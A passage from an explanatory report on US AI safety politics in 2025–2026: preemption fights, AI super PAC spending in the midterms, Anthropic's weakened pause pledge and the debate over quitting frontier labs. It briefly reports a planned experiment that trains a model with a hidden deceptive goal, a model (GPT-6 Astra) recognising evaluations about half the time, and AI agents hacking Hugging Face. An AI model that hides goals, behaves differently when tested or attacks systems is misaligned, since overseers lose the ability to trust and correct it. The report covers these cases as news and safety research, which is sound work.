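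A moratorium could also give safety advocates something to bargain with. Companies have little reason to accept strict safety rules while they can build data centres without them. Under the Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill, they could not build until Congress passed a law on AI, so they would have billions of dollars at stake in getting one passed. This is the strongest argument for joining the campaign, because it holds even if the moratorium itself would not slow AI by much. But the leverage depends on what would end the moratorium. If Congress adopts Hawley's condition instead, companies could build once they paid for power plants.

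Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* warns that activists who stop a data centre in their neighbourhood may lose interest in the larger questions about AI. According to The New York Times, populists on the left and right agree on little except that AI should be reined in.

Joining local campaigns may also tempt safety advocates to use arguments they don't believe. These campaigns tend to stress water use, a concern that some safety advocates think is greatly exaggerated, and Understanding AI agrees with them. A campaigner who privately dismisses the water argument but repeats it at a county hearing could face the charge Connor Leahy made against people who hid their support for a halt. Safety advocates can avoid this by giving their own reasons. Telling a zoning board that a data centre might help to create an uncontrollable machine may puzzle some residents,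 but about a third of Americans already see a high risk of extinction from AI.

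## Federal preemption and the money in the 2026 midterms

Congress can override state AI laws, a power known as federal preemption. Whether it should do so has been the main dispute between the AI industry and its critics since 2025. Congress has passed no safety law for frontier developers, so the only binding ones in the country are those of California, New York and Illinois. If a company persuaded Congress to override state laws, it would no longer have to comply with any of the three.

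### The Senate vote of July 2025

In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to President Trump's tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The clause included no federal rules to replace them. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate but is limited to matters that affect the budget. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore rewrote the clause so that states would have to refrain from regulating AI to receive a share of new federal broadband funds.

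Forty attorneys general from both parties objected, as did 17 Republican governors. Child-safety groups wanted states to be free to regulate chatbots, and musicians wanted to keep a Tennessee law against AI imitations of their voices. Safety advocates also objected, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, led by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson. No state had yet enacted a frontier safety law, but states later enacted three, all of which the House's clause would have blocked until 2035.

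Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with Cruz on a milder five-year version and then backed out. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. That margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz himself voted for removal, presumably because he had already lost and saw no point in making his allies defend the clause on the record. The failed deal is better evidence that support for the clause was weak. With 53 Republican senators and the vice-president's casting vote, Cruz could lose three Republicans and still win, but he apparently could not get enough of them to support even a version lasting half the original term.

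Supporters of preemption reasonably complain that three states in effect write the rules for the other 47, whose voters had no say, and that fifty different laws would be harder on a start-up than on Google. Opponents answer that cancelling the state laws would leave nothing in their place.

The argument is partly about whether a federal law should be a floor, which states could exceed, or a ceiling, which they could not. Under a ceiling, Illinois would have to stop requiring audits that Congress did not require. A safety advocate might gladly trade the three state laws, which cannot stop a dangerous release, for a federal regulator that can. But a weak federal law that was also a ceiling would be worse than the present arrangement, because states could no longer make up for what Congress left out.

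In December 2025, after Congress had refused to preempt state AI laws, Trump tried to do so by executive order. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. A president cannot cancel a state law by himself, so the order mainly threatened states with lawsuits and lost funds. New York still enacted the RAISE Act that month, and Illinois enacted SB 315 the next summer. In September 2026 Trump issued another order, "Inaugurating the Era of Superintelligence", which The Big Picture (2026) dismisses as renaming AI instead of regulating it.

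### Two funding networks

The industry's supporters began raising money within weeks of losing the Senate vote. In August 2025 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* reported that Silicon Valley executives and investors were putting more than $100 million into Leading the Future, a political network opposing AI regulation. The network copied Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake spends heavily against a few opponents to frighten the rest, and gives smaller sums to allies in both parties.

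Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, founded Public First a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes the networks' aims and the largest gifts to Leading the Future. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces some of the money behind Public First.

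| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Zac Moffatt, a Republican strategist; Josh Vlasto, a former Democratic aide | Brad Carson; Chris Stewart |
| Known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25m each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25m | Dario Amodei, $1m; Anthropic gave millions to a linked non-profit |
| Aim | Light regulation, and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
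| Midterm spending | At least $54m | Over $63m, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Neither network fully discloses its finances. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee reported only $50.3 million, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). Part of the rest may have been pledges, or money for the network's non-profit arm, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors. Anthropic barred the non-profit linked to Public First from spending its gift on elections, but a gift that pays for research and lobbying can free other donors' money for campaign adverts.

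The networks' spending adds up to about $117 million, but Tech Influence Watch, a tracker that Stan cites, counted $79 million from all AI super PACs. The tracker covers House and Senate seats, so it leaves out, for example, the $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race. Public First may also be counting spending that it did not have to report as support for a candidate.

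Neither network was very large by the standards of the 2026 election. Fairshake spent $166 million and Elon Musk more than $445 million, according to NDTV Profit. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million to campaigns in all, mainly to Republicans.

Several smaller groups joined in. Guardrails Alliance, which Shaunna Thomas founded in June 2026 to counter the industry's money, describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger AI regulation. You Can Push Back, another super PAC, is funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen but focuses on AI regulation. The conservative Alliance for a Better Future ran an advert in Kansas that praised AI and warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit".

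### The race Alex Bores lost

The two networks' biggest contest was for a House seat in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, co-author of New York's RAISE Act, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge, working from federal records, puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which is 42 per cent of the $50.7 million the networks spent on all the year's primaries.

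Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future therefore kept one author of an AI law out of Congress but didn't get an opponent of such laws in his place. The attacks may even have helped Bores at first. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reports that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, according to Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of the campaign group Encode. But Calvin is an ally of the pro-regulation side, and nobody can separate the effect of the attacks from that of the $15 million spent in response.

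The point of beating Bores was to scare other politicians away from writing similar laws, but there is little sign that it did. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois audit law about two weeks after the primary, and Gavin Newsom signed California's auditing bills in September.

Leading the Future also lost donors because of the victory. Greg Brockman, who had already given $25 million, dropped plans to give the same amount again after OpenAI employees protested. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in mid-October and said he would not donate again. The same month, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

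### Neither left nor right

In North Carolina, Public First opposed a progressive, whereas it would presumably have supported progressives if the two networks divided along party lines. One of its PACs spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, defeat the progressive challenger Nida Allam in the March primary. NDTV Profit reports that Foushee won narrowly, while Miller and colleagues write that she "sailed" to victory. After the November election she promised to regulate chatbots and demand transparency from AI developers.

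Public First also backed Republicans. It supported Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, who has introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear-related risks, and it spent $263,000 on Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska in his primary. Leading the Future spent nearly $600,000 on Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat, and over $300,000 on Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat.

Some candidates whom Leading the Future helped were less loyal than it might have expected. Byron Donalds, the Republican it helped in the Florida governor's race, supported state AI regulation that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails and says AI "could also destroy our kids".

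The networks therefore differ more over regulation than over party, though their differences over regulation are limited. Both promote AI and get much of their money from people who profit from it, so a voter who wanted AI development halted had no reason to prefer either.

### What the money can be shown to have done

In November Leading the Future could claim a win rate of 85 per cent and Public First 59 per cent. Those figures mostly reflect which candidates each group backed. A group that backed 40 candidates with a 95 per cent chance of winning and eight with a 40 per cent chance would win about 41 races on average, or 85 per cent, even if its money had no effect.

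Leading the Future's choices fit that pattern. Its Republican arm spent $747,550 on one Texas candidate and $511,025 on another in the March primaries, and both won more than half the vote. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* concluded that neither race had ever been close. CNBC reported that by mid-2026 the network had backed 28 candidates in primaries, of whom 25 had won and one had lost. The network then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

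In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) looked at the competitive races instead. Of the 12 called by the morning after the election, the side backed by crypto and AI money had lost nine. But more than $64 million of the $74.7 million spent on losing campaigns was crypto money in Ohio's Senate race, so the total is weak evidence about AI groups.

AI groups sometimes spent on opposing sides in the contest for the same seat. In North Carolina's 1st district, Leading the Future spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win the Republican primary, and Guardrails Alliance then spent $612,000 against her in the general election. She lost to the Democrat, Don Davis.

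Public First's best result was in Colorado, where Manny Rutinel, who had sponsored the state's AI law, unseated a Republican the network had spent $600,000 to oppose. You Can Push Back had already put $977,000 into Rutinel's primary campaign. But Democrats won competitive seats across the country that night, including many where no AI group had spent anything. In Alabama, Public First had spent $960,000 to help Republican Rhett Marques win his primary, but he lost the general election to a Democrat even though Republicans had redrawn the district in their favour.

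The largest AI-related spending in a competitive general election was in South Carolina, where groups linked to Leading the Future supported the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost a state that Trump had won by 18 points to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". White and NDTV Profit put the spending at about $4.1 million, while Stan and Miller and colleagues put it at $4.8 million. None of them explains the gap. The lower figure most likely leaves out one of the two committees involved, or payments they reported in the last days. The different periods the reports cover don't explain the gap, since White includes the primary runoff and still has the lower total.

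None of this proves that the money changed a result. Proving that would require comparing similar races with and without the money, and few races were similar enough in a year of such large Democratic gains. The money may still buy access to lawmakers, which helps the industry more than its critics because a group that wants no law only has to block a bill at one of many points in Congress. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out after the election that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

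### Whether AI moved votes

Before the election, each camp favoured a different poll. In Quinnipiac's September survey, nearly three-quarters of voters said they were more likely to vote for a candidate who supported stricter guardrails, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). But in a New York Times/Siena poll in October, fewer than 0.5 per cent named AI or data centres as the issue that mattered most to their vote, according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports an exit poll that included a direct question about data centres.

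| Survey, 2026 | What voters were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | Whether support for stricter AI guardrails would make them likelier to back a candidate | Nearly three-quarters said yes |
| New York Times/Siena, October | Most important issue, in their own words | Under 0.5% said AI or data centres |
| CBS News exit poll, November | How much AI data centres mattered to their vote | A major factor for over half |
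| CBS News exit poll, November | Most important issue, from a list | The economy, then the state of democracy |
| NBC exit poll, November | Whether AI will do society more harm or good | Two-thirds said more harm |

The exit poll in which 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor is consistent with the New York Times/Siena result. The exit poll named the issue for voters and let them call several issues major, while the Times/Siena poll asked them to name one issue themselves. Someone who worried about prices, corruption and AI, in that order, would count as an AI voter only in the exit poll.

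The smaller figure limits how much single-issue voters could have changed the result. If 0.5 per cent of voters cared more about AI than any other issue and all of them switched to the Democrats, the margin would have moved by one percentage point, since each switch changes it by two votes. Democrats won Texas by 11 points. AI could have mattered more as a second or third reason for switching, but those voters had other reasons too.

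Trump was a much stronger influence. About four in ten voters told the AP Voter Poll, a survey of some 80,000 people, that they had voted partly to show opposition to him, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Many of them presumably also disliked his stance on AI, so it is hard to tell which of the two influenced their vote.

Voters who worried about AI did not clearly favor the Democrats on the issue. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that Republicans had a small lead in September's New York Times/Siena poll on which party voters trusted more to handle AI. It was the only issue in the poll with an encouraging result for Republicans. The ABC poll a month later put Democrats only slightly ahead.

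Hashim, Irwin and Ford think AI was a bigger issue than industry groups admitted but a smaller one than safety groups claimed. That seems right. AI probably decided the ballot measures on data centres and helped in some close races where candidates campaigned against the technology companies. The evidence does not support claims that AI produced the Democratic majority.

Politicians may draw a stronger lesson from the result. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran adverts against technology companies or data centres. Many of those Democrats won. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology companies, told Politico that her party's promise to beat China at AI "did not resonate at all". If members of Congress believe that Republicans lost seats over the issue, they will act on that belief whether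 or not it is true.

### What the new Congress could pass

When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will have about 256 of the 435 House seats and 55 or 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They will be able to pass bills in the House on their own, but they won't have enough votes to end a filibuster, which can block most Senate bills, or to override a veto.

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
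|---|---|---|
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 4 or 5 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 or 12 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | About 34 |

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate, because Republicans such as Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn have pushed for action. He thinks overriding a veto would be much harder unless sponsors weakened the bill so much that it did little.

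Wiblin suggests four ways round a veto. Congress could begin with measures popular enough in both parties to pass by a huge margin, such as making companies protect their models from Chinese theft or tightening controls on chip exports. He is less sure about whistleblower protection, compulsory incident reports and kill switches, but thinks they might also have enough support. Congress could attach other provisions to the annual defence and spending bills, which a president is reluctant to veto. Wiblin would use those bills to fund a larger CAISI, the federal office that tests AI models. Senators could also refuse to confirm officials whose views on AI they reject, and committees could question company staff under oath.

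Hearings are the easiest of these because they require only a majority. Representative Greg Casar, co-sponsor of the bill to ban superintelligence, threatened before the election to call AI chief executives before Congress. Democrats have since opened an investigation into the Commerce Department's approval of chip sales to China, according to *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm also expects bills on frontier safety, incident reporting, chatbots for children, AI pricing, job losses and data centres' energy costs.

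Democrats may disagree about which of these to pass first. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) predict that the party will split, because many different kinds of Democrat won and all will want policies that voters notice in their own lives by 2028. That favours lower electricity bills and safer chatbots over protection against catastrophe, which voters would notice only if it failed.

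The vote count in Congress is much more favorable to the states. A bill to override their AI laws would need either 60 votes in the Senate, which Republicans do not have, or a budget bill like the one in 2025, a process Republicans no longer control. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat in line to chair the Senate's commerce committee, has opposed overriding state laws, and 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress in September to forbid it. WilmerHale therefore thinks broad preemption is unlikely. The remaining risk is that Democrats accept a ceiling on state laws in exchange for Republican votes for a national standard. Hunt's appeal for "a broad coalition" sounds like a first step toward such a deal.

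State enforcement is likely to grow in the meantime. Democrats took five attorney general's offices from Republicans in November, including in Texas, where Nathan Johnson has promised to audit the state's consumer, competition and employment laws for gaps concerning AI.

### The Democrats of 2028

Several Democrats who may run for president took positions on AI in the same week of September, after Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic. At least 22 elected leaders, mostly Democrats, responded to him within a day, according to The Big Picture, a political newsletter that compared the possible candidates' proposals.

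| Possible candidate | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Representative Ro Khanna | A federal agency; criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models; the Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence |
| Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | The Sanders–Casar ban; strict safety standards; public oversight |
| Pete Buttigieg, former transport secretary | Federal regulation like that of aviation and nuclear energy; a kill switch |
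| Governor Gavin Newsom | California's laws as a national model or floor; study of a kill switch |
| Governor JB Pritzker | Immediate action by Congress and the industry |
| Senator Chris Murphy | A regulator that lets research continue safely |
| Senator Mark Kelly | A trust fund for retraining workers and building infrastructure |
| Governor Wes Moore | A state framework to protect residents, workers and children |

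Only Khanna and Ocasio-Cortez support a ban, as co-sponsors of the House bill. Buttigieg said that AI "of course" threatens humanity, but the aviation-style regulation he wants would let companies keep building more powerful models once officials were satisfied. Kelly's plan is mainly about jobs. Even the two co-sponsors don't fully share the safety movement's reasons. Ocasio-Cortez told her supporters that the biggest threat to humanity is "the tech oligarchs themselves", which is closer to the AI ethics critics' view than to MIRI's.

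None of these people could sign a law as president before January 2029. Wiblin sees growing evidence that companies could fully automate AI research as early as 2027, and he does not expect Congress to override a veto without another shock at least as big as the Hugging Face attack. He wants California to pass much stronger rules immediately as a stopgap. California can do this only if Congress does not preempt state AI laws.

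## Whether safety advocates should build frontier AI

As long as no law can stop a dangerous model, AI companies set their own pace, and some of the people setting it belong to the safety movement. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they wanted to build AI more carefully. Others in the movement think nobody who takes the danger seriously should build frontier AI. By November 2026, when Anthropic went public, many of them were calling the company reckless.

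### The case for a careful developer

The argument for a company like Anthropic assumes that somebody will build superintelligence whatever any one company does. If so, a careful company that drops out only gives the lead to a careless one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising advanced AI, says developers continue partly because they believe they are racing less responsible rivals and partly for commercial reasons, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026).

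A company at the frontier can also study dangerous behaviour directly. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described an experiment that Evan Hubinger was preparing at Anthropic in 2023. He wanted to train a version of Claude, the company's model, to deceive its users. It would have a public goal, such as giving helpful answers, and a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. His team would then apply the standard training method, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers, and see whether the secret goal survived. If it did, developers would know that this method can fail to remove deception.

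That experiment needs a capable model that researchers are free to retrain, but not necessarily the most capable one, so a university could try it on an open model. The case for working at the frontier is stronger for studying dangers that only the newest models show, such as the hacking skill that OpenAI's agents used against Hugging Face.

Supporters also hope that a safety-minded company will set an example and that lawmakers will listen to it. Anthropic promised to pause at certain levels of danger, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta made similar promises. Anthropic's support for California's SB 53 made it harder for opponents to claim that no frontier company could operate under the law.

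Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited that support in autumn 2026, when Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode publicly asked what kind of company Anthropic really was. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists Amodei's other examples, which include delaying the Mythos model, filtering out dangerous biology, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and standing up to the Pentagon. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions cost Anthropic a lot.

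### The case against

Critics answer that Anthropic has sped up the race. Calvin's own list included deals for $500 billion of computing power and a team that designs chips. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* argues that Anthropic, by focusing on models that write code, has done more than any other company to advance recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds the next generation of AI without human help.

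Anthropic's own statements to investors support part of this charge. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the company's filing with the American financial regulator describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, and presents this as a possible competitive advantage. Mowshowitz's *AI #193* quotes an amended version, which warned that the company might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Because a company can be sued for misleading investors, these statements are harder to dismiss as marketing than a remark on a podcast.

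Critics also complain that respected experts make dangerous work look acceptable. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes the podcaster Liron Shapira as saying of Anthropic's staff that "if they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Rob Miles, a YouTuber who was debating him, thought Anthropic was well placed to handle the safety problem but said it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence. Holly Elmore of PauseAI's American branch judges individuals more harshly, saying in Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic* that nobody can be serious about safety and work at Anthropic.

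Nobody can measure how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic. Some of its researchers would have worked for OpenAI or Google instead, and its customers would have bought from them. But the argument that someone else would have built frontier AI anyway is weaker when the company relied on the safety movement's own money. Jaan Tallinn, one of the movement's main donors, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part, according to amuseonx's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter hostile to safety groups.

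### What became of the promise to pause

In its 2023 responsible scaling policy, Anthropic promised not to train a model unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safeguards were adequate. Keeping that promise could have meant stopping training while competitors continued.

Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its new policy, which Amodei and the board approved unanimously, commits the company to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. Anthropic will delay development only if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant, according to Slashdot's summary of a TIME report. The company also promises to publish a risk report every three to six months.

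Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" if competitors were "blazing ahead". Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* linked the weaker pledge to the Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic. That link is doubtful because the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to lift its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the pledge, which was about training, had little to do with either.

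The two conditions make the new promise much weaker than the old one. Anthropic decides for itself whether they are met. If a rival overtakes it during a delay, Anthropic is no longer leading and may resume, so the delay only has to last as long as its lead, as in the surgical pause. If every company adopted the same rule, AI would still advance, because each could resume as soon as another passed it.

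Other companies have also weakened their safety commitments. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that in 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found weakened or abandoned promises to pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The reviewers still ranked Anthropic first for safety, but gave it only a C+. Rivals did at first copy a careful company's commitments, as some had hoped, but those commitments held up no better than the ones they were based on.

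Anthropic has an unusual structure that might protect a decision to delay. An independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect most of the board even now that the company is on the stock market, as Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) explains. Dossier says the founders have kept 50.1 per cent of the votes, so other shareholders would find it hard to overrule them, whether they wanted a risky model released or delayed. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a critic's view that fundraising and competition drive the company's decisions more than its formal safeguards do.

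### Jacob Coxon resigns

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He accused both companies of racing to self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that many people at OpenAI did not understand what was at stake, while people at Anthropic did but believed they had to reach superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly.

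Current employees publicly agreed with him. Hubinger replied that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. Marks wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried, and that many staff desperately wanted to slow down.

Within a day the thread had more than 123 million views, by amuseonx's count, and many American politicians had responded. Two days after the resignation, Anthropic said it had stopped several attempts to use its models to develop biological weapons, which gave Democrats more reason to demand regulation, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*. The British politician Darren Jones called for a treaty on the "safe and regulated development of superintelligence", as City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning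 dogs IPO push* reports. Jones wanted governments to supervise the development of superintelligence, but Coxon's admirers at MIRI would rather governments prevented it.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected that Coxon had revealed nothing. When WIRED asked Coxon whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he answered, "No, not yet." Sacks also pointed out that The Wall Street Journal had published its story 18 minutes before the thread appeared, so somebody must have briefed the paper. Somebody probably did, but people who resign in protest often talk to a newspaper first. Sacks's first objection is fairer, because Coxon only made a forecast and described what his colleagues believed. Hubinger and Marks confirmed his account of their beliefs under their own names, but those beliefs do not prove the forecast.

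Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable exits or mass statements about safety from frontier companies since 2023, including a letter that more than 1,100 employees signed in July. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left in May 2024 amid disputes over safety, and politicians hardly reacted. The Hugging Face attack had probably made them more willing to listen by the time Coxon quit. Someone who resigns next year hoping for the same effect can't count on politicians being as receptive.

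### Pacing the frontier

Four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the Indian news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, the essay set out three steps: AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, the companies would coordinate the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

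An embedded evaluator would see more than an auditor who reads documents afterwards, and could warn about a model before its release, but a warning would not by itself stop the release. Rodriguez writes that testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether its GPT-6 Astra model was safe, partly because it recognised about half the time that they were testing it. OpenAI released Astra anyway, although it had earlier paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security, at considerable cost.

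The second step would do more to slow AI, but Anthropic cannot take it alone. Competitors who agree to delay their products may break antitrust law, so an Anthropic spokesperson told City AM that the industry needed a "lawful, verifiable way" to pace the release of powerful models. Without one, each company has a reason to keep going. On 29 September Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, summarized the company's position as "You can't do safety from second place" (Shapira, *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*, 2026). Critics have quoted the line ever since. No company will slow down first if they all believe this.

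A leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress gave critics a new reason to doubt the company's lobbying. The bill would have overridden a good deal of state law. Calvin said it seemed intended to stop states from blocking dangerous AI, and that it set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block it. In June, Amodei had asked for federal power to block or reverse a release. Mowshowitz thought the draft had some good provisions but was not clearly better than passing nothing.

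### Scott Alexander against SURA

In early November the argument moved from Anthropic's conduct to general strategy, when Scott Alexander published "Against SURA". SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". According to the definition Mowshowitz quotes in his reply, *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), SURA's supporters believe that companies, employees and countries that understand the danger should stop even if their rivals don't. They think employees should quit whether they make models more powerful or safer, and even if they consider their company better than its competitors.

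Alexander supports a pause, provided that everyone joins it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 427*, from March, he had complained about people who falsely claim that any pause has to be unilateral. He calls a global pause Plan A, after the AI Futures Project's proposal *AI 2040: Plan A*. Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* describes the proposal as calling for the United States and China to stop training frontier models until alignment has progressed far enough. His Plan C is everything people might do if no such pause happens. Humanity would then depend on the leading companies employing people who care about alignment, and SURA tells those people to leave.

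Mowshowitz breaks this argument into separate claims and answers each.

| Alexander's claim, as Mowshowitz summarises it | Mowshowitz's answer |
|---|---|
| Many actions that help Plan A reduce the chance of survival if Plan A fails | True in general, but often false of the particular actions people criticise |
| Raising public awareness helps Plan A, while convincing companies about alignment helps Plan C | Each helps both plans, to different degrees |
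| SURA hurts Plan C | Yes if everyone followed it, but a little more of it could help or hurt |
| Plan A is best but will probably fail, so much of the hope lies in Plan C | True, and Alexander's strongest point |
| The movement should back Plan A and prepare for Plan C | True of the movement as a whole, but not obviously of each person or group |
| SURA harms even Plan A | Probably false |
| The movement has agreed on SURA | False; even mild versions are a minority view |

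Much of this disagreement is about how many researchers leave. If every careful researcher left Anthropic, the company would presumably become less careful, but one departure hardly changes its research and may get politicians' attention. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so Anthropic's safety research lost nothing when he left. That makes his departure an easier case for Mowshowitz than Hubinger's resignation would be.

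Alexander also says that SURA makes sense only to someone who holds some combination of four beliefs: that alignment is nearly hopeless, at least without a pause; that racing to superintelligence is wrong in itself; that racing uses up valuable time; and that people who quit help bring about a pause. Mowshowitz replies that there could be other reasons for SURA even if all four were false. He thinks the last two are obviously true to some extent, and that the real question is how much time racing uses up and how much quitting helps.

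They disagree more on the moral question. Alexander compares working at an AI company to using its products. Mowshowitz finds the comparison appalling, because paying for a chatbot adds a little to a company's income, while its researchers are making the thing that might kill everyone. He also rejects the defence that someone else would do the work anyway. Still, he allows that a person might decide to do something somewhat evil for a good enough reason, so a researcher at Anthropic would still weigh harms against benefits, much as Alexander would.

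### How dangerous is a race without a pause?

Their remaining belief, about alignment, matters most. Alexander puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent and thinks a really good version of Plan C would work at least 90 per cent of the time. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, told him it was "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. Mowshowitz is unsure. He agrees with Alexander that success without a pause would mean patching today's models well enough for them to take over alignment research. But he sees several ways for that to fail, including sloppy work inside the companies, and considers 90 per cent a reasonable estimate of the chance of doom.

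Some invented numbers show why this difference decides so much. Suppose humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving after a global pause, and a campaign for one raises its chance of happening from 20 to 30 per cent. The campaign also drives careful people out of the companies, which lowers the chance of surviving without a pause. Then:

total survival = (chance of a pause × survival after a pause) + (chance of no pause × survival without one)

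| | Moderately dangerous race | Very dangerous race |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a pause, before the campaign | 50% | 10% |
| Survival without a pause, after the campaign | 40% | 5% |
| Total survival before | 20% × 90% + 80% × 50% = 58% | 20% × 90% + 80% × 10% = 26% |
| Total survival after | 30% × 90% + 70% × 40% = 55% | 30% × 90% + 70% × 5% = 30.5% |

The campaign raises the chance of a pause by the same amount in both columns, but it is a mistake in the first and worthwhile in the second. Someone as pessimistic as the second column assumes has almost nothing to lose in Plan C. The campaign lowers survival without a pause by 5 points there, but even if it did the same 10 points of damage as in the first column, cutting survival from 10 per cent to nothing, the total would still rise from 26 to 27 per cent. In the first column, the campaign is worthwhile only if it lowers survival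 under Plan C by less than about 6 points.

Alexander's 25 per cent risk implies an even higher chance of survival, 75 per cent overall. Given the invented figures for a pause, the chance without one would be about 71 per cent, and a campaign would be worth running only if it lowered that chance by less than 3 points.

Mowshowitz would instead change the chance of survival without a pause, because he expects reasonable forms of SURA to help even if no pause comes. If the campaign in the first column raised that chance from 50 to 52 per cent, the total would rise to about 63 per cent and the two plans would no longer conflict. Some evidence supports his view, since Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators within days of Coxon's resignation. But the company had also just faced the Hugging Face attack and the staff letter, and nobody outside it knows which of these events moved Amodei.

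### The MisAnthropic Statement

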